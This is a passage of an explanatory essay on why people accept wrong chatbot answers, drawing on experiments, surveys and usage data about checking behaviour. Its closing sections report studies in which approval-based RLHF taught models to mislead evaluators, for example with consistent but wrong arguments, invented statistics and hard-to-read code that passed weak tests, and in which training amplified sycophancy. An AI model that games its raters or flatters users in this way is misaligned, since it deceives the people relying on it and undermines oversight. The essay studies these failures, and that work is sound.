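Among people who asked the AI and got a wrong answer, trust in AI was the most consistent predictor of following it. In the pooled data, people whose trust was one standard deviation above average had over four times the odds of adopting the wrong answer, rather than rejecting it and solving the puzzle, compared with people of average trust. Those odds were about half as high for people one standard deviation above average in enjoyment of thinking, and almost two thirds lower for people that far above average in intelligence scores.

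In Study 1, people with higher intelligence scores followed wrong advice less, but enjoyment of thinking made no reliable difference. In Study 2, neither trait predicted whether people followed the chatbot's advice once they had asked for it. The effect of intelligence in Study 1 is hard to interpret because intelligence also helps people solve the puzzles. Someone who has already worked out that the ball costs 5 cents can reject "10 cents" without examining the chatbot's explanation closely.

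### Why these results fit both views

The two views differ on whether a visible flaw makes people much less likely to accept a wrong answer. Shaw and Nave did not vary how visible the flaw was, since every wrong answer in their experiments was tempting.

Suppose the chatbot answers that the ball costs 10 cents, because $1.10 minus $1.00 leaves 10 cents. A participant who surrenders will type "10" without reading the explanation. A participant who scans will read it, see numbers from the puzzle and a correct subtraction, find that the answer matches their own first thought, and also type "10". The experiment records the same result for both. If the chatbot had answered that the ball costs three dollars, more than the bat and ball together, the two participants would probably have behaved differently.

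The error in "10 cents" is only partly hidden. Readers need no outside knowledge to find it, but they must do a sum that the answer doesn't prompt them to do. Shaw and Nave's results therefore show that people often skip an easy check, not that they skip reading the answer.

Shaw and Nave's classification of the responses doesn't settle whether people examined the answers either. They counted it as surrender whenever someone consulted the chatbot and followed wrong advice, and as offloading whenever someone rejected wrong advice and answered correctly. By this rule, someone who examined the explanation for two minutes and was convinced would count as surrendering, while someone who ignored the chatbot's reply and solved the puzzle alone would count as offloading.

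The right answers provide some evidence for surrender. "5 cents" should seem odd to anyone whose first thought was 10, and a scan might catch that conflict with what the reader already believes. Yet participants in Study 1 rejected only 7.3% of the right advice. The rejection rates alone cannot rule out the scanning view, however, because some people may have noticed the conflict, read the explanation and found that it was correct.

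Experiments that varied the flaw count against the strict view that nobody scans. In Chen's experiment, contradictions made people less likely to agree, which could not have happened if everyone had ignored the text. But the researchers put the answers on the screen, and the participants' task was to respond to them. *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026) reports Shaw's argument that this differs from letting people decide whether, when and how to consult a live chatbot. A person who has chosen to ask may only want the answer, and may read less carefully than a participant asked to judge a paragraph. If so, experiments like Chen's underestimate cognitive surrender.

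A better test would make the chatbot optional, add an obvious flaw to some of its answers at random, and record what people read. *Is That Clear?* (2026) comes close to part of this design. In that study, 360 of the 540 AI responses broke a condition of the task, participants could use a response unchanged, and the software timed their review. But the software made them wait at least 20 seconds before moving on, so they could not glance at an answer and accept it right away.

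Both behaviours may be common. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied records of real chats and found that the times when users check or challenge answers are concentrated in some conversations. Eye-tracking data in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) show that readers look more at the early part of an answer than at the rest, so people may also scan only part of it.

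### Planted errors, tempting answers and small rewards

Critics can object that Shaw and Nave planted the errors. A chatbot that is secretly wrong half the time on short puzzles is unlike the ones people use every day, and someone who has usually received good answers has reason to trust the next one. The 73.2% figure therefore applies only to these puzzles. But researchers need to control the errors to measure their effect, and in Dolan's article Shaw describes the experiments as a clean demonstration rather than a full map of how people use AI.

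*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) also provides evidence from outside the laboratory. It analysed 3.2 million records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. The study compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require the student to manipulate a plot on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. The study detected no change among ten-year-olds, who have less freedom to use AI.

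Results from a separate set of placement tests suggest that AI was the cause. The time students spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems only when they were unsupervised. Under supervision, students' odds of answering a word problem correctly also fell by 25% relative to graph problems, which suggests that they had learned less.

Rismanchian and colleagues interpret this pattern as large-scale cognitive surrender. But they did not observe students using AI, and the study and test data came from different groups of students. Four of the five authors work for the company that owns ALEKS. The records also cannot show whether students who pasted in a problem looked over the chatbot's solution before submitting it. They are good evidence that students hand over whole problems, but weaker evidence that students accept the answers unread.

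Another objection is that people often reach the tempting answer on their own. *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* quotes Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick, who reported that almost everyone they asked was at first inclined to answer 10 cents. In Study 1, people working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong. Many who appeared to follow the chatbot's wrong answer would therefore have given it anyway.

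Setting the chatbot to give wrong answers lowered people's accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all the puzzles, including those on which they never consulted it. If it had no effect on those, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points on the puzzles where people did consult it. People gave the chatbot's wrong answer on about 80 out of every 100 of these puzzles. By this rough calculation, the chatbot changed the outcome on about 27 of those 80, and people would have got the other 53 wrong without it.

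So about two thirds of the apparent surrender in Study 1 may have been people accepting an error they would have made themselves. The remaining third is stronger evidence of surrender, because those people would have solved the puzzle alone but gave a wrong answer after consulting the chatbot.

Participants also had little to lose. In Studies 1 and 2, nothing depended on getting an answer right, so copying the chatbot was an easy way to finish. In Study 3, people still followed most of the wrong advice when right answers earned money, which partly answers this objection. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) likewise reports that wrong advice still has an effect when people are paid for accuracy. But 20 cents and a lottery ticket are small compared with a tenant's deposit. Shaw told Dolan that the next step is to study surrender where more is at stake, in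 medicine, law and education.

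## The view that people check only when checking is worth the effort

On this view, people can check AI answers and do so when they expect the benefit to exceed the effort. A participant who copies a chatbot's answer to a puzzle worth 20 cents may be using their time sensibly if checking it would take five minutes. If this view is right, the same person should accept a film recommendation at once but look up the dose of a medicine, even if both answers are equally well written.

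Checking takes time, and many people use AI to save time. One respondent to Kelley's survey said they didn't check because "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step". *Alignment Debt* (2025) observes that most research on trust and verification concerns fields such as medicine and law, where mistakes have obviously serious consequences, and that less research looks at how the burden of routine checks adds up.

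People also make mistakes by doubting right answers. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered questions with AI help. The teams did not take correct advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped them, while wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer.

### When a check pays for itself

A simple rule expresses the trade-off. Let *e* be the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* the chance that the check finds the error, *L* the loss that the person avoids by finding it, and *c* the cost of checking. (Earlier, *d* was the chance that a reader notices a flaw while reading. Here it applies to whatever check the person is considering.) The person should check when:

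e × d × L > c

Suppose 5% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, a check finds half of the errors, and using a wrong answer creates an hour of extra work. A check then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.5 × 60 = 1.5 minutes, so it is worth doing only if it takes less time than that. If 20% of the answers are wrong, a check is worth doing if it takes less than 6 minutes.

When less is at stake, even a short check can take more time than it saves. If a mistake wastes ten minutes instead of an hour, and 5% of answers are wrong, a check is worth doing only if it takes less than 15 seconds. That is enough time to reread a paragraph but rarely enough to find and read a source.

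The rule also shows why a sensible person might use the seems-good-enough heuristic. In the earlier example of a chatbot that is wrong 10% of the time, the chance of an error was 40% when the reader noticed a flaw and 7.6% when they didn't. If a mistake wastes an hour and checking catches half of the errors, checking saves an average of 12 minutes in the first case and about 2.3 minutes in the second, so a five-minute check is worthwhile only when the reader has noticed a flaw.

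The two views predict different behavior when mistakes have worse consequences. If a mistake wastes three hours, the same five-minute check is worth doing even when the reader noticed no flaw, because it saves nearly 7 minutes on average. A reader who weighs the effort of checking against its benefit will now check, while one who only looks for flaws will still accept the answer.

By this standard, the tenant probably should have checked. Looking up the deposit rule on an official website might take five minutes and would almost certainly reveal the error. If the chatbot is wrong about such rules 10% of the time, the lookup finds 90% of the errors, and a mistake wastes four hours, checking prevents about 22 minutes of wasted time on average.

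The rule does not specify who bears the loss from a wrong answer. An employee who sends a client a wrong answer may lose little, and so may skip a check that would be worthwhile if the client's loss were counted too. The prospect of embarrassment gives the employee more reason to check. Some of Kelley's respondents said they check because a mistake would make them look stupid or because the work goes to a client.

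### The maze experiments

Economists and psychologists have long argued that people weigh mental effort against its rewards. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to AI advice. Earlier experiments had found that explanations did not make people better at rejecting wrong advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that those explanations had not made checking the advice much easier. If someone has to answer a question about a passage, for example, reading the AI's reasoning can take as much effort as reading the passage.

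Researchers tested the idea in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to work out which of four exits a maze led to, and a simulated AI suggested an exit that was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. Following a highlighted path is much easier than solving a large maze, but it saves little work in a small one.

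In the first experiment, the highlighted path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes but reduced overreliance in large ones. Without the highlighted path, participants overrelied on the AI more in medium mazes than in small ones. The cost-benefit account predicts both results.

When the explanation was a list of written directions ("left, up, right"), participants accepted wrong suggestions more often than with a highlighted path, and about as often as with no explanation. In a small exploratory experiment, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. Participants also accepted wrong suggestions less often when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

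The last experiment measured how much people value an easier check. Participants repeatedly chose between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion and earning fewer credits for solving it with an explanation as well. The researchers adjusted the lower payment after each choice to find the amount that made the two options seem equally good. Participants gave up about 19 more credits for highlighted paths than for written explanations, and about 17 more for highlighted paths on medium mazes than on small ones. These sums were small, since 100 credits were worth at most ten cents.

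The experiments show that people reject more wrong advice when errors are easier to find, but they are weaker evidence that people choose whether to look. Someone who accepts a wrong exit from a large maze may have decided not to check, or may have tried to follow the route and got lost. The blue path result equally supports the view that people scan for obvious flaws, because the path makes a hidden error visible. The credit experiment comes closer to measuring a choice. It shows that people will pay for easier work, but not that they weigh the effort of checking before accepting an answer.

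A maze is also unusually easy to check, because a person can follow the whole path and see whether the suggestion is right. A tenant who asks a chatbot about the law can't check the answer just by reading it carefully.

### Explanations that save no checking

Later experiments used tasks other than the maze, and their results are mixed. *The effects of explanations on automation bias* (Vered, Livni and colleagues, 2023) tested several kinds of explanation in a game and a simulated radiology task. Explanations helped people finish sooner but did not reduce overreliance, and sometimes increased it.

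Written reasoning seems especially likely to make people rely too much on AI. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which studied decisions about tutoring, written reasoning increased overreliance, while highlighting parts of the text had no notable effect. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of helping people judge AI answers against a source document. People who also received a language model's explanation relied on the AI more than those who had only the document, and missed errors as a result.

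The cost-benefit account is compatible with these findings. A written explanation may make an answer seem less likely to be wrong without making an error easier to find. In terms of the rule, the explanation would lower the reader's estimate of *e* but leave *d* and *c* about the same.

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that partial explanations reduced overreliance in two experiments, one on finding the shortest path through a network and the other on correcting spelling and grammar. This result is harder to explain, because an incomplete explanation leaves the reader with more work and so should make checking less attractive. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that measures which force people to think, such as a compulsory wait, work by making it more burdensome to rely on the AI. Partial explanations may work the same way. But if extra work can count against checking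 in one experiment and against relying on the AI in another, the account can explain almost any result after the fact.

In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), the overreliance of simulated users rose from about 2% to 38% as tasks got harder, and on hard tasks it fell to 16% when the AI was good. The direction matches the maze results, but because simulated users follow rules that researchers wrote, simulations can't settle whether people check only when checking is worth the effort.

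### What people say they do

Many people say they check AI output selectively. Kelley and colleagues at Google and the Ad Council Research Institute found that 75% of the 890 people who gave usable answers said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always do. Another 18% said they do not check. Respondents said they check when a topic is important or work-related, and don't check when they are using AI for entertainment, when they trust the system, or when checking would defeat the purpose of using AI.

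Some of this checking was reading through the answer for tone or grammar rather than verifying it. Only 25% described comparing the output with other sources, though others may have done so without mentioning it, because the question was open-ended.

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their use of ChatGPT. Among those who used such tools, 38% said they always verify the output, 51% said they do so selectively, and 11% said they never do. A quarter said they decide whether to check based on the likely consequences of an error. One person accepted answers to simple questions but checked material for a university essay.

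Another respondent came close to stating the decision rule. This person was more likely to verify an answer the more harm a mistake could do, the less they could judge it from their own knowledge, and the more illogical it seemed. The harm corresponds to *L*, and an illogical answer raises *e*. One person can thus combine the two views, using apparent flaws to estimate the risk and the stakes to decide whether the risk matters. Others mentioned only the flaws, including one who checked answers only if they "seem wrong or unclear to me".

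People choose news sources in a similar way. According to CJR, the Northwestern interviewees who got their news from AI still went to established outlets for high-stakes stories.

In these accounts, people may overstate how carefully they check. Some of Ryser's respondents said they always verify, then admitted to accepting AI summaries uncritically. Estimates of how many people skip checking also vary greatly between surveys. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, six times the share who told Ryser that they never verify. The figures differ partly because the 66% can include employees who verify selectively.

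For experienced users, lack of time may not be the main obstacle to checking. *How people check Claude's work*, published in September 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, draws on interviews with 129 people who had signed up for the company's courses. Just over half described checking the AI's work against something external, such as a document, a test or another person. Sixty-two named something that made checking difficult, most often a lack of expertise. Anthropic had expected time pressure to be the most common obstacle. In the decision rule, a lack of expertise lowers *d*, because a person who can't tell good code from bad gains little by looking at it for longer.

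### What records of behaviour show

Records of behaviour show much less checking than the surveys suggest. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026, all with several exchanges. Users visibly checked facts in 8.7% of them and questioned the AI's reasoning in 15.8%. In experiments, most people don't open the sources.

The records don't include checks users make outside the chat, so the true rate is higher than 8.7%. That figure is also a share of conversations rather than a share of people, which is what surveys report.

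The cost-benefit view predicts low rates of checking if most questions matter little, but cognitive surrender predicts them too. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know whether people check the answers most worth checking.

Anthropic's data give some reason to doubt this view. When Claude produced something such as a document, an app or code, users visibly checked facts in 5.5% of conversations, compared with 9.2% of other conversations. They were also less likely to question Claude's reasoning. Perhaps the finished look of the output made checking seem unnecessary. But users may have tested the code outside the conversation, and factual accuracy may matter less in designing an app than in answering a question.

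People check much more when the subject seems important and checking is easy. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people hard medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. Links and a search panel appeared on the same screen, and the software recorded their use. By the paper's estimates, participants who saw plain answers clicked a link on about 56% of questions and searched the web on about 34%. Some said they checked because AI had given them wrong answers before. Participants may also have checked because the prominent search tools made them think they were supposed to.

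Another group in this experiment saw a diagram that broke the AI's answer into separate arguments and showed how uncertain the AI was about each. They clicked links on about 32% of questions and searched on about 25%, but their answers were no more accurate than those of people shown plain text. One participant saw no need to check because the tool had summarised the key information. The diagram seems to have replaced outside checking without being as effective.

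### Experiments in which the AI is often wrong

Much of the evidence that people accept AI answers too readily comes from experiments with a very unreliable AI. Theta and the chatbot that gave people the bat-and-ball puzzles were each wrong half the time, whereas current models are usually right on ordinary questions. People who think we check only when it is worth the effort can therefore object that accepting answers without checking is a sensible habit, and that these experiments test it in conditions where it is bound to fail.

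*Passing the Buck to AI* (Mei, Pang and colleagues, 2025) allows a rare comparison between an AI's natural error rate and the rate in an experiment. In July 2023, the researchers asked ChatGPT whether 30 statements about food were facts or myths, and it got three wrong. For the experiment, they reversed six of its right answers and showed each participant ten verdicts, four of them wrong. If a mistake wastes an hour and a check finds half of the errors, a check is worth up to 3 minutes at the natural error rate and up to 12 minutes at the experimental one. Someone whose checking habits suited the real ChatGPT would have checked far too little in the experiment.

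The 810 participants could choose whether to see ChatGPT's verdict, and they asked for it on 30% of the statements. They also opened its explanation on 23%, so they usually looked at the AI's reasons when they consulted it. The table shows how often they judged a statement correctly. The last two rows combine the measured scores for different error rates.

| | Saw the AI's verdict | Did not see it |
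|---|---|---|
| AI right | 90% | 84% |
| AI wrong | 23% | 57% |
| Overall, if the AI is wrong 40% of the time | 63% | 73% |
| Overall, if the AI is wrong 10% of the time | 83% | 81% |

People who consulted the AI did worse than people who did not at the experiment's error rate, but they would have done slightly better at ChatGPT's natural error rate. The break-even point is an error rate of 15%. The same behaviour can therefore be harmful in an experiment and helpful outside it. The calculation is rough, because participants chose when to consult the AI and may have done so on the statements they found hardest. ChatGPT's error rate also comes from only 30 statements and a model that is now more than three years old.

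The objection weakens any estimate of how many wrong answers people accept in daily life, but it doesn't weaken comparisons within an experiment. Someone who accepts three quarters of an AI's wrong answers will accept 375 errors in 1,000 answers if half the answers are wrong, but only 75 if a tenth are.

### Why a low average error rate is not enough

Users rarely know the chance of error for the question at hand, which the decision rule requires. A chatbot may be very reliable on most subjects and unreliable on a few. Suppose it is wrong 1% of the time on nine tenths of a person's questions and 41% of the time on the rest, for an average of 5%. With the same hour at stake and checks that find half of the errors, a check is worth 18 seconds on the reliable subjects and about 12 minutes on the unreliable ones. A person who knows only the average will value every check at 1.5 minutes. If a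 check takes three minutes, they will never make one, even on the unreliable subjects, where it would save an average of about four times as much time as it takes.

One person in Kelley's survey wanted to know "how frequently AI is wrong", and another asked which categories were more reliable. Vasconcelos's participants were better placed than ordinary users to judge how reliable the AI was, because they had practised with it beforehand and learned after each maze whether their answer was right.

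Experience with a chatbot is a poor substitute for that practice. Some of Kelley's respondents checked at first but stopped because the answers were usually accurate. Once people stop checking, they learn only about errors that cause trouble or look wrong, so hidden errors may not reduce their trust. In Ryser's survey, 14% of users were unsure whether they had ever encountered a hallucination, a plausible but false output. One wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected".

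Rare errors are also harder to notice. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes the prevalence effect, which researchers have documented in visual search. When people look for something rare, such as a diseased cell among healthy ones, they more often conclude that it is absent and miss more of the cases that do occur. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) notes that people get worse at detecting a rare signal the longer they watch for it.

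If the prevalence effect applies to AI answers, improvements in accuracy will help users less than the drop in errors suggests. Suppose a chatbot's error rate falls from 20% to 5%, and its users become less alert and notice a fifth of the errors instead of half. The number of errors in 1,000 answers falls from 200 to 50, but the number that users accept falls only from 100 to 40. The effect should be strongest for people who scan for flaws. A tenant who looks up the deposit rule can notice the difference between twenty-one and thirty without staying alert for errors.

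*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) offers a first hint of how quickly alertness can fade with AI. Participants oversaw an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, and some of its work contained defects that gave no sign of failure. Participants fixed 12 of 24 of these defects when the task came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. The size of the drop is uncertain with so few cases, but people who use a reliable chatbot will usually see many good answers between failures.

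## The view that human checking is sound but AI writing defeats it

When a reader accepts a wrong answer from an AI, the fault may lie with the text. The three views described so far blame the reader, who overlooks flaws, never looks for them, or decides that looking isn't worth the effort. On this fourth view, people judge what others tell them rather well, but they rely on signs that AI writing doesn't give. The chatbot gave the tenant the wrong number of days for the deposit with no sign of doubt. A neighbour giving the same number might have said "thirty days, I think, but that was years ago", and the tenant would have looked up the rule.

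### Why people are hard to fool

Psychologists use the term "epistemic vigilance" for the mental habits people use to judge whether to believe a speaker and a message. In the book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) and an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the French cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argued that these habits work well.

Mercier begins by arguing from evolution that communication lasts only if both sides gain from it on average, because listeners who usually lost by believing what they heard would have evolved to stop listening. For instance, some gazelles jump on the spot in front of wild dogs. The dogs can treat this as a sign of fitness because a sick or lame gazelle can't do it.

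According to Mercier, people check a message in several ways:

- They compare it with what they already know. Someone who hears that there is an elephant in the backyard notices that this clashes with what they know about elephants and backyards.
- They weigh the reasons. People who get a trick puzzle wrong change their minds quite easily when someone shows them a good argument for the right answer.
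- They judge the speaker's knowledge and motives. Nobody believes even a brother who advises them to fold at poker.

Mercier thinks that people err more often by trusting too little than too much. When they see another person's estimate of the length of the Nile, they move their own estimate only about a third of the way towards it (a weight of advice of about 0.33). Mercier also agrees that tired or distracted people become less willing to change their minds, the opposite of what cognitive surrender would suggest. Shaw and Nave's results only partly fit this, because people under time pressure followed the chatbot somewhat less but still took most of its wrong advice.

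Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* agrees with Mercier that critics have exaggerated how gullible people are, but disputes his claim that vigilance makes deception rare.

Mercier was not worried about AI persuasion, though he admitted he knew little about language models. One reason was that people already have more to read than they have time for, so most AI-written propaganda would go unread. Another was that people judge a plausible claim mainly by its source, and trust sources that would suffer if the claim proved false. The first reason doesn't apply to a chatbot, whose user has asked a question and wants to read the answer. If the second is right, the tenant has to judge "thirty days" mainly by its source, because the answer is plausible, but it's unclear what the chatbot would suffer if it were false.

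### Signals that cost a model nothing

In *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, Maynard (2026) argues that language models have "honest non-signals", qualities that would be good evidence in a person but aren't in a machine. A chatbot really is fluent and helpful and has no visible selfish motive. But a person who speaks fluently about a hard subject has usually had to learn it, whereas a model writes fluently about everything. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) bases a similar argument on the handicap principle from biology, which holds that a signal is reliable only if sending it burdens the sender, as jumping in front of a predator does for a gazelle.

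Readers lose a useful cue when every answer is fluent. Suppose that half of the people someone might ask know the answer, and that 80% of those who know speak fluently, compared with 20% of those who don't. A fluent speaker then has an 80% chance of knowing. If a model is always fluent but right only half the time, a fluent answer from it has a 50% chance of being right. A reader who judges the model as they would a person will put that chance at 80%, which is far too high.

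People do discount some signals that are easy to produce, such as an advertiser's claim to sell the best mattress. Maynard suggests they may not discount a chatbot's prose because it looks as if it took effort, has no obvious sales motive behind it, and responds to the reader's own question, which would take a person some attention.

Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, responds directly to Mercier. Kubsch accepts that people are hard to deceive in human conversation, because confident speakers risk their reputations and face consequences over time for being wrong. But Kubsch argues that training a model to produce what readers prefer makes it sound like a trustworthy speaker without that accountability. On this view, people's ability to judge what they are told is intact, but the cues it depends on are no longer reliable.

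AI companies also have reputations, and lose customers if their chatbots are often wrong. This gives the tenant some reason to trust the chatbot in general, but no way to tell which of its sentences to doubt, because the penalty depends on overall performance. A human expert who fears embarrassment will hesitate on the particular point they are unsure of, which would have shown the tenant what to doubt.

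Kubsch's main example complicates the claim that human checking is sound, because it shows how a student can notice a problem with an answer and still not act on it. The student asks why a dropped ball bounces a little lower each time. If the AI answers that each bounce simply uses up energy, a student who knows that energy is conserved will reject it. If it answers instead that gravity does negative work on the rising ball, so that a little energy dissipates, the terms are correct but the explanation is wrong. Gravity returns on the way down all the energy it takes on the way up, and the ball loses energy to heat and sound when it hits the floor. A student may sense that this answer doesn't quite fit but accept it anyway because it sounds expert.

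Maynard and Kubsch present theories, not experiments. Maynard points out that vigilance is partly learned. People became sceptical of advertising over the twentieth century, and if AI errors follow learnable patterns, they may adjust to chatbots faster than evolution would allow.

### What length and confident wording do

Mark Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people judge AI answers from the text alone. According to their university, UC Irvine (2025), 301 Americans each received 40 questions from a large test of school and professional knowledge, along with a language model's answers, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. The researchers looked for a calibration gap, which is the difference between people's confidence in the answers and the model's own internal confidence in them. They also looked for a discrimination gap, which is the difference between how well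 people and the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

Participants consistently overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. A long answer from a person may show that they know a lot, but a model can write a long answer as easily as a short one.

In another experiment, the researchers made the model's wording match its internal confidence, from "I am not sure the answer is A" to "I am sure the answer is A". Participants' confidence rose and fell with the wording, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is good evidence for the view, because people used signs of doubt when the answers included them.

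*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) tested how reliable such wording is when nobody has tuned it. GPT-4o and two Llama models answered 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages, with prompts that made them include wording about certainty. When GPT-4o used strongly confident wording, it was wrong 15% of the time, ranging from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. The two Llama models were wrong 39% and 49% of the time when they used such wording, and their answers were about as accurate when the wording was hesitant.

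The researchers then showed bilingual people hard geography questions with only the opening words of an AI answer, such as "I think it's". Participants chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer themselves. Hesitant openings generally reduced reliance, but the same people ignored them more often in Japanese than in English. GPT-4o hedged in 59% of its Japanese answers, in keeping with ordinary Japanese usage. Readers may pay less attention to a hedge they see often.

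Participants never saw the rest of the answer, so they had little except its tone to judge by, and tone may matter less when people can also read facts and reasons. The models also date from 2024. But Rathi and colleagues cite a finding relevant to everyday use: people rely on plain statements even more than on statements that stress certainty, and models seldom express doubt unless a user asks them to. A plain answer without "I think" could therefore have been enough for the tenant to rely on the chatbot.

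### Do people question polished work less?

The AI Fluency Index gives some evidence from real use. Users checked facts less often in conversations where Claude produced something such as a document or an app, which Anthropic calls an artifact. Such conversations made up 12.3% of those studied. In them, users were also 5.2 percentage points less likely to point out missing context and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning.

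In conversations with artifacts, users were more likely to explain their goal (by 14.7 percentage points), specify a format (14.5) and give examples (13.4). They also refined the work over several exchanges more often. Across the whole sample, conversations with this kind of refinement were 5.6 times as likely to include a challenge to Claude's reasoning. Conversations with artifacts should therefore have contained more challenges, but they contained fewer. This makes it less likely that these users were simply in a hurry.

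Anthropic's comparison doesn't establish that polish was the cause, because it compared different tasks rather than rough and polished versions of the same work. Anthropic also could not see checks made outside the chat, and the sample probably contains many early adopters.

Polished writing can't explain every failure to notice errors either. Most of Kim's participants accepted Theta's wrong answers even when the answers were self-contradictory, and most people overlook the flaw in the question about burying survivors, which no AI wrote. Human checking is therefore less sound than people who hold this view think, even when the signs of error are present.

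### How training on approval can hide errors

Chatbots may lack visible flaws partly because of how developers train them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the process works roughly like this:

1. A model writes several answers to the same question.
2. People compare the answers and mark the ones they prefer.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these preferences.
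4. They adjust the first model so that it produces answers to which the reward model gives high scores.

A rater who notices no flaw in a wrong answer will reward it like a right one. To see the effect, suppose for simplicity that raters approve or reject one answer at a time. With *e* again as the error rate, *d* as the raters' detection rate and *f* as their false-alarm rate:

approval rate = (1 − e)(1 − f) + e(1 − d)

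If 40% of answers are wrong, and raters reject half of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones, they approve 77% of all answers. Training could raise this to 87% by cutting the error rate from 40% to about 18%. It could also reach 87% without correcting any answers, by making the wrong ones so smooth that raters reject only a quarter of them. On hard questions, making wrong answers smoother may be much easier than correcting them.

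Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes a bad habit more common. Their example is sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief, but part of the mathematics applies to any habit. In an idealised version of RLHF:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

In this formula, *e* is a constant, about 2.718, and β measures how strongly training favours high rewards. Suppose that 30% of a model's answers show the bad habit, and that the last factor averages 1.5 for them and 1 for the rest. The bad answers' share rises to (0.3 × 1.5) ÷ (0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 1), or about 39%. If the factor averages less for the bad answers than for the rest, their share falls.

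Training amplifies a habit only if the habit earns higher rewards, and it has little to amplify if the model almost never showed the habit before training. When training pushes hard for high scores, a few bad answers with very high scores can be enough to amplify a bad habit, even if bad answers score lower on average. Shapira and colleagues found in computational experiments that rewards often favoured agreement over correction.

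### An early demonstration

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training a model on human feedback makes its wrong answers harder for people to catch. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program. The models were small, with about seven billion parameters.

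For the reading task, the researchers trained one version with a reward model based on people's judgments of similar arguments and another with a reward model based on general chatbot ratings. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study mostly wrote simple tests themselves.

They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge answers from before and after training, without saying which was which. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes and could run the program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

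| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that it fell by 1.8 points for the version trained on general ratings, compared with the 9.4-point rise in approval. Wen and colleagues calculated the last two columns using only questions the models got wrong both before and after training, so the rise is not due to a different mix of questions.

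Less effort also doesn't explain why people accepted more errors. The readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the students spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds versus 540). Cognitive surrender can't easily account for this result, because these people were trying to find mistakes and still missed more of them.

The trained model's arguments also had fewer visible flaws. Before training, one argument began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments for wrong answers tended to be consistent, and some included invented statistics that readers found convincing. Its programs also became harder to read, so the students had to rely on their own tests. In one case, a program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The program the model wrote before training passed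 58.3% of the full set but was easier to recognise as wrong.

When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models' answers became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The approval-based rewards seem to have caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the training for the reading task. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the code cut them to roughly 480. They used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, and it classified 86–88% of the examples as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues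 reran the original code, the trained model chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the training for the version based on general chatbot ratings, using a newer model, the full passages and a prompt to reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original experiment had found no improvement. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text alone does not explain the original pattern. They did not test whether the newer model or the new prompt made the difference.

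Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain models in the other two setups. They found that the code cut off about a third of the programming problems, and that a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They still accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' feedback.

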